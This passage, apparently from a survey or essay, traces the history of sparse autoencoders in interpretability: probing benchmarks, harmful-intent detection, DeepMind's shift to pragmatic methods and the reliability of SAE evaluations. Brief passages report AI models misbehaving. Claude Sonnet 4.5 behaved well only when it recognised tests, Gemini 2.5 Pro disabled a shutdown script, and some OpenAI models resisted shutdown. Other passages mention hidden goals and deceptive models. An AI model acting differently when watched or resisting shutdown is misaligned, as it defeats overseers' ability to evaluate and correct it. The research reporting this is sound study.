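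Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test. They chose probing because people already use it, for instance to look for signs of unsafe behaviour, and because there was reason to think SAEs would help. An ordinary linear probe on a model of this size has to fit about 3,500 weights, and with only 20 labelled examples, many settings of those weights fit by chance. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer weights to fit, so a chance fit is less likely.

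They collected 113 datasets with yes-no labels. Some were easy and some they expected to be hard, such as deciding whether a newspaper had printed a headline on its front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They built an SAE probe for each dataset in four steps:

1. Run the language model, Gemma 2 9B, on each training text and record the activation at the last token in layer 20.
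2. Pass the activation through the encoder of an SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope release.
3. Average each latent over the "yes" examples and over the "no" examples, and keep the k latents for which the two averages differ most. They used k = 16 and k = 128, out of as many as a million latents.
4. Fit a linear probe to those k numbers.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

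Trying many SAE probes and reporting only the best test score can make SAEs appear to have an advantage they don't have. If five SAE probes are no better than the baseline, and each independently has an even chance of beating it on the test data, the best of the five will beat it 31 times out of 32. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem with a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows". They trained five kinds of baseline probe, picked the best one on a separate validation set, and recorded only that probe's test score. Then they added the SAE probes to the collection and repeated the procedure. The change in the test score measures how much an engineer would gain from having SAEs available.

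Adding SAE probes to an engineer's options can lower test performance. For example, suppose logistic regression, the standard linear probe, scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.87 on test data. An engineer who chooses by validation score would pick the SAE probe and get 0.87 on test data, instead of the 0.90 they would have gotten without SAEs.

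| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Out-of-distribution test data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

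The quiver procedure doesn't work in the last two conditions because the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression there. The procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets in the first condition and on up to 40 in the harder ones. The engineer would therefore often have used an SAE, but without benefiting from it on average.

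A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who had labelled it "mentions of living rooms" from English examples would have had no reason to suspect that it would miss the phrase in French.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Most had improved on the usual measure, reconstruction error for a given number of active latents, but this brought little or no measurable progress on probing. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between datasets.

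The test slightly favored the baselines. The researchers used layer 20 throughout because the baselines did best there. A model might represent a concept with a few clean directions in layer 12 but spread it over many in layer 20. A dense probe could then combine the many weak signals, while a probe restricted to 16 latents couldn't. This might explain a few of the cases where SAE probes lost. But the paper's core results also held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs that another group had trained.

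### Wins that disappeared

In late 2024, Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, the paper's two lead authors, had reached a much more hopeful conclusion. After a two-week research sprint, they reported in a forum post that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across 60-odd datasets and various amounts of training data, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When many training labels were wrong, SAE probes beat the baselines more often than not. They recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

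In February 2025 they wrote at the top of the post that their results were now substantially more negative and that SAE probes were not a useful addition after all. Since the post cites an Anthropic study from October 2024 as recent, the reversal took about four months at most. The same people made the claim, found the evidence against it and withdrew it. Kantamneni and colleagues presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025, months after the DeepMind team had acted on it.

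Much of the reversal probably came from a change in what was being tested. A method that wins 27% of the time can still be useless if nobody can predict when it will win. The sprint counted wins after the fact, whereas the quiver procedure requires the engineer to choose a method before seeing the test scores.

Better baselines removed other advantages. The October 2024 study, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, had found SAE probes slightly ahead at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes pooled information over the whole text, taking each latent's highest value at any position. This suits latents, which stay at zero until their concept turns up, so the maximum records the strongest evidence anywhere in the text. They had pooled the raw activations in the same way for their baseline. But a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own, and its maximum can come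 from any word. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of baseline works badly, and built one that learns where to look:

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a_t = softmax(x_t · q).

Here x_t is the activation at position t, and v and q are lists of learned weights. The list q determines how much each position counts, and v is an ordinary linear probe. This is the attention component from the film-review classifiers, used without claiming that its weights explain anything.

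| What the probes could read | SAE probes win on |
|---|---|
| Last token only, for both | 2.2% of datasets |
| Whole text for SAE probes, last token for baselines | 19.6% |
| Whole text or last token, for both | 8.7% |

In the middle row, SAE probes appear nine times as successful as in the first, but more than half of the increase came from letting them read more of the text than the probes they were compared with. The 8.7% in the last row is still four times the starting figure, but the difference may be only three datasets, too few to mean much. Kantamneni and colleagues write that they ran the pooling test on 60 datasets, but no number of wins out of 60 gives these percentages, which fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

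The two lead authors had been most excited about using latents to find faults in data, but here too baselines did nearly as well. One latent helped tell human writing from ChatGPT's, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe could tell them apart without learning anything about style. When they later ran logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, which points to the same fault.

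In a well-known set of sentences labelled for grammar, an SAE latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly disagreed with the labels, and often the labels seemed to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences, but the single latent did considerably better on them than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. This was the clearest advantage for SAEs left in the paper. It makes sense, because a probe made of one fixed latent can't learn labelling mistakes.

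Bricken and colleagues may have been right about the single dataset they studied, which Kantamneni and colleagues could not obtain. Kantamneni and colleagues also describe probing as only a proxy for usefulness, and acknowledge that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues had meanwhile been running their own test. They reasoned that if SAEs were one day going to help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, that could be scored objectively, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose to train a probe to detect harmful user requests and test it on kinds of request it had not seen in training.

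The team based this choice on a theory that probes can learn three kinds of pattern. Noise exists only in the training examples, and its effect disappears with enough data. Spurious correlations hold throughout the training source but nowhere else, like the full stops in the ChatGPT texts. The true signal holds everywhere. The team assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and the typical phrasing of people who mean harm. If SAEs had latents for these concepts, a probe restricted to a few latents should rely on them and avoid noise and spurious correlations, while a dense probe, which uses the whole activation, might learn any of the three kinds of pattern.

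The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. The out-of-distribution test drew on different sources, including prompts that look harmful but are not. The researchers also altered many of the prompts. Some alterations were meant to get a harmful request past a model's safety training, while others kept an alarming text but changed the instruction so that answering it would do no harm. The out-of-distribution test used alterations that had not appeared in training. The researchers labeled each prompt by the user's intent, regardless of whether the model refused. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20.

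Dense linear probes had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out-of-distribution. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new examples from the same sources, but they were distinctly worse out-of-distribution. The theory predicted the opposite, that sparse probes would do slightly worse than dense ones on data from the same sources and better out-of-distribution.

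The researchers suspected that the training data had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, not on actual conversations. The researchers therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones by continuing their training on chat data. Both approaches helped about equally. Fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe, and none of the variations they tried closed the rest.

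They also ran a test that didn't use sparse probes. They trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which should do as well as a probe on the original activations if the SAE preserved everything relevant. With the Gemma Scope SAEs, it trailed by 0.002 or less on the training data and on new examples from the same sources. Out-of-distribution, it trailed by 0.048, or 0.039 after fine-tuning. The SAEs had discarded some information about harmful intent, which hardly affected performance except on out-of-distribution data.

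The dense probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could show that SAEs were worse but could hardly have shown that they were better. The team was as surprised by how well the linear probe did as by how badly the SAEs did. It would still have been encouraging if the SAEs had come close to the probe while working in a different way. Goodfire, a company that releases its own SAEs, has since argued that recent evaluations may underrate SAEs in practice because they mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little change in the data. That argument fits the near-perfect scores here, but it fits less well with the experiment's focus on new kinds of prompt, or with the probing paper's use of wrong labels and translated texts.

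SAEs helped in one way that the scores don't reflect. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes they reported. This clean-up also helped the dense probes, which would otherwise presumably have learned the question marks and generalised worse. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the problem without SAEs unless they had read through the data, though they mention that Kantamneni and colleagues managed something similar without SAEs.

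### Why did the sparse probes fail?

Smith and colleagues offered four explanations and guessed that several were at work:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it.
- It may be one, but current SAEs learn the component concepts badly.
- Some of the components may be missing from the SAE altogether.
- SAEs may have latents for the spurious patterns as well as the true ones, so that restricting a probe to a few latents does nothing to favour the truth.

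The first explanation would mean a problem with the method itself, or with harmful intent as a concept, since what counts as harmful depends on the values of whoever writes the labels. The second and third would call for better SAEs. If the fourth is right, a person could remove the suspicious latents, but the team had in effect already done this when it cleaned the data. One experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers said they were now a lot more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here.

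One reader of the forum post argued that linear probes and SAEs are meant to find different things. A linear probe trained on clean data finds the best available direction for the concept in the labels, while an SAE is meant to find the concept the model itself uses, which might overlap with the labels 98% of the time and still be a different concept. The reader compared this to a general whose foreign troops have their own idea of honour, which he needs to understand to predict what they will do. On this view, interpretability researchers should care about the model's own concept, and a more damning test would be whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. Nobody in the discussion had run that test, though it seems a good one.

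### What the team announced

The team was deprioritising "fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, which is narrower than the post's title suggests. It would keep SAEs as one of its tools. Smith and colleagues denied that they were giving up on SAEs, that SAEs were useless, or that nobody should work on them. But they no longer believed that a little extra work on SAEs would make models easy to interpret. They also speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs, because investing so heavily had made most sense while people could hope that SAEs would transform everything else.

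The team still wanted some SAE research to continue, but with much less effort on lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity and much more on the flaws that limit SAEs on real tasks. They could imagine returning to SAEs if someone made real progress on those flaws. Meanwhile, they planned to compare two versions of a model, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

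The post also contained a new training recipe that reduced the number of latents that fire on a large share of all words and are often uninterpretable. When a reader asked whether the recipe was principled, a member of the team agreed that it might be hiding the problem and said they would probably have checked it more thoroughly if they had been continuing with SAEs. The decision to deprioritise SAEs left the method's reputation partly intact, but it was already affecting the team's work when the post came out.

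Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening, but not enough by themselves to justify changing course, because "no individual negative result is a strong update". Nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs, so any one failure might come from a badly chosen task, and any one success from a lucky pick. They were troubled by how few successes there were, because if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find convincing cases where they beat the baselines. The existing cases mostly involved simple concepts, as in stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code pattern.

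If SAEs beat the baselines on half of all useful tasks, four independent attempts would all fail about 6% of the time, so four failures are strong evidence against SAEs being that broadly useful. If SAEs won on only a fifth of useful tasks, all four attempts would fail 41% of the time, so the failures would be unsurprising. This fits the team's wording, since it had given up the idea that SAEs would help across the board but still expected them to help in some situations.

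The four attempts were not fully independent. The two probing projects shared two researchers and used the same model family, the same layer and the same collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope, so any weakness peculiar to that collection would have affected both. Kantamneni and colleagues' check on Llama makes this less likely, and Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. The positive results were biased too, because researchers tend to choose tasks on which they expect their method to do best.

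### What did the probing results test?

The announcement started the exchange on X that Marks copied to the forum. Nanda had written that a complete and crisp breakdown of activations into concepts should have done better at out-of-distribution probing. Marks disagreed, saying that even if an SAE split activations into human concepts perfectly, he wouldn't necessarily expect a probe on a few of its latents to generalise much better than a dense one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. That might have been true, but it is hardly a claim about SAEs, and he thought the arguments for it had always been weak.

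Marks concluded from this that flaws in SAEs themselves, such as poor reconstruction, should lower confidence in SAEs, but that losing to an obvious method from outside interpretability should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, because it suggests the field is less needed than people thought. He counted linear probes as an outside method when they are used only as classifiers and nobody examines the direction they find.

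Marks admitted that unexpectedly strong baselines had recently lowered his own confidence. In an auditing exercise he had helped run, simple search through the training data had done well. A simple baseline also did well against SHIFT, a technique he had worked on. A classifier that reads people's biographies can come to rely on their gender. With SHIFT, a person picks out the latents that seem to be about gender and removes them, without needing data that separate gender from the intended label. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also does well. Marks thought this made the demonstration less impressive but did not undermine the argument for SHIFT, because on a harder problem there may be no list of words to delete.

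Nanda replied that the probing work was only one reason he had changed his mind so drastically. Several attempts at useful tasks had failed, a number of flaws had surfaced, and the few successes seemed niche or consisted of discovering things. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. He thought that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should work on tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if they had scored slightly below the linear probe, but a large gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts, either because they were poor SAEs or because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts.

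Marks is right about the sparse probes, and the team had already partly conceded the point when it questioned whether an ideal SAE should win. But his objection doesn't apply to the other test, which used a dense probe on SAE reconstructions. A perfect SAE would reconstruct every activation exactly, so the probe would lose nothing, but it lost up to 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. This is direct evidence that the SAEs were incomplete on a matter people care about, though it is little evidence about interpretability in general.

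Marks did accept one kind of probing experiment as fair, in which a person reads the latents' labels and decides which latents the probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar with a language model instead of a person. The model ranked eight latents by relevance to the task, and the researchers kept only the most relevant. On two of the datasets with altered test texts, this raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when the texts changed.

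Other members of the team came closer to Marks's wider conclusion than Nanda did in this exchange. Conmy agreed with most of what Marks had written. He said that he had become less confident in interpretability more broadly and had done little mechanistic work since the project's first experiments. Rajamanoharan compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but often divide it in odd places. He wrote that once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method trained with labels will probably test it better. He largely accepted that interpretability beats the baselines on fewer tasks than people had thought, but he still considered the work worthwhile because methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs may not always be enough.

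They also disagreed about what makes interpretability valuable. Marks attributed only about 35% of its value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated, and suspected that Nanda and Rajamanoharan attributed nearly all of it to that. He thought most of the value came from cases where researchers know what to look for but can't collect data that isolate it. His example was distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it thinks the human believes. Both give the same answers wherever the human is right, so labelled examples may not separate them. CCS was designed to solve a similar problem. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as they now put into interpretability.

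## How far did the rest of the field follow?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team suggested that the field was putting too much work into SAEs. Other researchers acted on this only in part. Anthropic and Goodfire kept using sparse methods, academics published at least as many papers about them as before, and the DeepMind team itself released a larger set of SAEs than its first. In the same period, new experiments raised doubts about the scores that had made SAEs look good.

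### What DeepMind said and what it released

Google DeepMind's December 2025 post on pragmatic interpretability went well beyond SAEs. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer a network completely. It would now pick a safety problem, find a task on current models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. It would use more complicated tools only if these failed. The team still welcomed SAE research with a concrete goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming, but it no longer counted lower reconstruction error as progress.

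The main example came from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour in the usual tests unexpectedly fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a steering vector from its activations.

With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. DeepMind's researchers reported that a vector computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts was the best method available, and that SAEs did not beat it. In 2024, they would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one.

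This is one case, and the account comes from another company's researchers, though Lindsey commented on a draft. The vector might also have contained something related to misalignment, so subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. DeepMind's team doubted this but thought it important to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out any blackmail, so Lindsey's team had to experiment further to understand what was happening. Choosing a good vector took judgement, much as choosing good latents does.

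In another example, the team studied a model without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning, concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more, and added to the prompt that shutdown took priority. Gemini then always complied. Another organisation later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted shutdown.

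One commenter objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important science, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin forecasting the uses of theories they hadn't yet invented. The team had partly conceded this in advance. It had answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was just giving up, and it thought undirected research might produce the biggest insights. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do.

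On 19 December, the same team announced a new set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes it as, to the team's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. To produce it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The company said the tools would let outside researchers debug unexpected behaviour, audit AI agents and develop safeguards against problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. It also promised support for "even more ambitious research", which is odd given that the team had scaled back its ambitions a few weeks earlier.

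Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a forum post three days later, addressed the apparent contradiction. The team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, but it still hoped the ones it was releasing would be useful to the community. The release covers every layer of ten models, with base and chat versions at each of five sizes.

Parts of the new collection's design address known flaws. For the chat models, the team fine-tuned the SAEs it had trained on the base models, which the researchers had to do themselves for the March harmful-intent test. The team also used the Matryoshka method, which reduces feature absorption, and a penalty on latents that fire too often. Repeating the March test with the new SAEs would show how much of the earlier result came from weaknesses in the old ones.

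The release fits the March plan to keep SAEs as tools while doing less research on improving them. It is weak evidence that the team had regained confidence, because tool releases lag behind opinion, but it does show that the team expected others to keep using SAEs. The company says the first Gemma Scope supported safety research on hallucinations, secrets that a model knows, and safer training.

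### Sparse methods at other groups

Gemma Scope 2 also contains transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of a model component instead of reconstructing their own input. A transcoder takes the activation x that enters the component and uses a few active latents to predict the output y. Its training loss is ‖y − ŷ(x)‖², usually combined with a sparsity penalty or constraint. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and later ones. Researchers can replace parts of the model with transcoders and trace how one latent influences another, which an ordinary SAE doesn't show directly.

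DeepMind's team credits cross-layer transcoders, part of Anthropic's 2025 work, with revealing that a model plans ahead, and counts this among the real successes of sparse methods. It also credits SAEs with helping to extract a goal that researchers had trained into a model. The paper on that exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, lists among its contributors Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham, who each led one of the two 2023 papers that launched SAEs on language models. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) includes the paper, so the boundary between the new approach and the old one is not sharp.

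Lindsey's team also appears, from DeepMind's account, to use sparse features as one tool among several. When the team finds an odd behaviour, it tries features, probes, steering and other tools until it understands what is happening. Moving from SAEs to transcoders would not in itself answer the criticisms, since DeepMind's team found that both have similar strengths and weaknesses.

Goodfire was more enthusiastic. Its essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Eric Ho, refers to events of mid-2025. The essay presents SAEs and transcoders as current methods and argues that methods which need no labels and improve with more computing power have repeatedly outperformed others in machine learning. One of its examples is Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. Scientific models suit this work because researchers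 can check some findings against measurements. The company was also developing parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations.

Goodfire markets itself on the idea that people can understand and edit AI models, so its optimism is unsurprising, but it was also still doing the kind of research that DeepMind had cut back. In November 2025 it published *Priors in Time*, which Lamsiyah and colleagues list in their survey among new ways of organising an SAE's latents. The design separates new information from information that can be predicted from earlier text.

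OpenAI's 2024 TopK design also stayed in use, both directly and through BatchTopK, a variant that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Kenny Peng and colleagues argued for a narrower role in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If researchers already know the concept, they can collect examples of it and train a probe or build a steering vector directly. An SAE is at a disadvantage here because it learns its latents independently of the task and discards some information. If nobody knows what to look for, there are no labels to train a probe on, and an SAE's long list of candidate concepts is valuable even if it is incomplete. DeepMind's team had reached much the same view.

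One of its examples started with Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using SAEs to study why models make up facts. Without setting out to, they found latents that seemed to fire on a person or other named thing only if the model knew facts about it, and others that seemed to fire only if it didn't. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or claim ignorance on easy questions. Anyone can check the effect by reading the model's answers.

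The CLaS-Bench benchmark tests how well steering methods make a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while steering with SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

The slogan has exceptions, so it is better as a default than as a rule. SAEs appear to do better than other methods at spotting personal information in text, though they do worse on English text alone. In unlearning, switching latents off for every input gave mixed results, but Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues reported improvements when they first checked whether the input concerned the forbidden topic.

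Discovery is also harder to score than probing, which may make SAEs look better than they are. Suppose a researcher uses a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 262,000 latents to compare two sets of texts that don't really differ. If each latent has a one in a thousand chance of appearing to differ, about 262 will, and some will probably have labels that suggest a plausible explanation. The labels may also be wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work showing that one description can fit unrelated latents, and that inserting cue words can undermine a label such as "abstract reasoning". The hidden-goal exercise was also easier than it sounds. DeepMind's team noted that a small part of the investigators' data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

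### Tests against random controls

In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues checked whether automated interpretability scores were meaningful by applying them to random models, which ought to score poorly. The random models got scores similar to those of trained models. When the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, its title had changed to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which shifts the focus from SAEs to the scores.

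SAE latents from random networks can score about as well as those from trained ones because a random network still receives different numbers for different words, and some of that difference survives its layers. A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" can therefore get an excellent score in a model that has learned nothing. SAEs may still find more in trained models. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the scores as similar in several of the settings tested, and an average over many latents can hide large differences in what the latents represent.

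Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 directions, then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at once. Earlier tests, including Conjecture's in 2022, had typically used about twice as many directions as dimensions. This data had 32 times as many, which is closer to what researchers assume about real models.

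In one version all the directions were equally common, and in the other some were much rarer than others. The table shows how many of the true directions each design recovered:

| SAE design | Equally common | Some much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the directions were equally common, BatchTopK came close to only 3 of the 3,200. Yet the three failing designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which most people would have considered fairly good. With 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, a combination of 20 wrong ones can often come close to the activation. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its limit applies to each input, which leaves less room for such wrong combinations.

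All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the version with rarer directions. The researchers drew each direction's frequency evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. An SAE can miss most of these directions and still score well. Because the frequencies span 4.3 powers of ten, the most common fraction q of the directions accounts for about 1 − 10^(−4.3q) of all activity, so an SAE that learns only the most common 8% captures about 55% of it. This may be good enough for a summary of a model, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to detect deception or a hidden goal, which may be active in very few texts.

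The second experiment used activations from two real models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three handicapped kinds. The first could not change its decoder directions from their random starting values. The second could change them only slightly. The third could not change the encoder weights that determine which texts activate each latent. If the usual scores reflect what an SAE has learned, the handicapped SAEs should do much worse, but the differences were small:

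| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Handicapped SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Part of each handicapped SAE still learned, so "random" is too strong a word for them. In the second kind, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which still allows 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. If u is a real concept, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 to that concept, far more than two random directions have in a space of about 2,300 dimensions. SAEs of the first kind had tighter limits on their directions but could still learn when to switch each latent on. The experiment shows that the scores depend surprisingly little on the frozen parts,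 not that the trained SAEs learned nothing. The researchers conclude only that the current measures can't certify meaningful latents.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

In May 2026, David Chanin, who had co-discovered feature absorption, audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference in the score was noise. From the spread s of these scores, he calculated that the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each could reliably detect is about 3.9 × s.

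| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one probe but not others, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. By the same standard, the 0.03 gap between the interpretability scores in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment is probably real, since it is about twice the smallest reliable difference. Fully trained SAEs may be slightly better than the handicapped ones on that measure, though Chanin calculated the threshold on a different SAE.

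The last two measures had a worse problem. When Chanin set them to 500 latents and scored SAEs repeatedly during training, both scores fell, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Scores on the spurious-correlation test, which builds on Marks's SHIFT technique, also fell for two of four SAEs at the usual setting of 10 latents. Chanin recommends against using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

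He then compared SAEs that differed only slightly, as designers usually do when they look for improvements. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. The measures' rankings of very different SAEs agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44, but for the similar SAEs the average was 0.08. A designer who tested a small change once, on one of these scores, would often have measured little more than the effect of the random seed.

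The most reliable measure in the audit was the probing test on 113 datasets, which Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled for the study that found SAEs unhelpful. Chanin attributes its reliability to its larger number of datasets and more careful method of fitting probes.

These two critical papers also continue the work on SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues offer their handicapped SAEs as a check for future designs, and Chanin wants better benchmarks because he thinks the field needs better SAEs. DeepMind's team had responded differently to the same difficulty, moving most of its effort to tasks where success doesn't depend on such scores.

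### Papers and people

Lamsiyah and colleagues collected 138 studies up to 12 October 2026. Adding up their counts by main topic gives the following:

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 12 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying latents | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Speech, images and other media | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
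| Other topics | 0 | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| All studies | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The counts show nothing like a collapse, but the survey warns against reading them as a growth curve. Its search focused on work from 2024 onwards, and it includes only studies that fitted its scope. It also dates each study by the version it cites, so the preprint that Heap and colleagues released in January 2025 counts towards 2026. This moves some work from before DeepMind's announcement into the period after it. On the other hand, the 2026 count was incomplete because the year was not over and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had yet to take place.

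Speech, images and other media account for 10 of the 13 additional studies in 2026. Without them, the total rose from 52 to 55, which is closer to a plateau than to rapid growth. Papers mainly about SAE design fell from 12 to 10, while papers on safety rose from 6 to 9. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are consistent with what DeepMind's team had asked for, which was less work on new designs and more on putting SAEs to use. Academics may have made that shift for their own reasons.

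Many of the people now publishing on SAEs work outside the companies that scaled the method up in 2024. More than twenty works in the survey's bibliography appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a conference on language processing. Korznikov is at HSE University in Russia, and Chanin is at University College London and the research organisation Decode Research. The survey probably exaggerates this shift, because it draws on scholarly databases and conference proceedings, where forum posts and company blogs seldom appear. Its bibliography includes the probing paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, but not DeepMind's March 2025 announcement.

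Staff estimates are even less useful for measuring change over time. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety puts pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60 full-time equivalent researchers, against 50 to 100 on its page for sparse coding. If both are roughly right, more people still worked on SAEs and related methods than on the approach that DeepMind's team was recommending. In the Goodfire essay, Ho guessed that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world. If that is also right, at least a third of them worked on sparse methods.

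None of these figures is very reliable. The reviewers say in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) that they aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) it was about one hour, so a difference between the two editions could reflect closer reading instead of a change in staff. The names listed under pragmatic interpretability include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to work on it full time. The categories also overlap, since someone who uses an SAE to audit a model for a hidden goal could reasonably count in either.

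## Did publishing on blogs first speed up or slow down the corrections?

The attention dispute took place mainly in preprints and conference papers, but much of the argument over CCS and SAEs began with blog-first publishing, meaning that researchers posted results on a forum, a lab's site or a personal blog before a reviewed paper, or instead of one. This avoids the wait for reviewers but skips their check, so it could have sped up the corrections or slowed them down.

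### Who checks the work, and when

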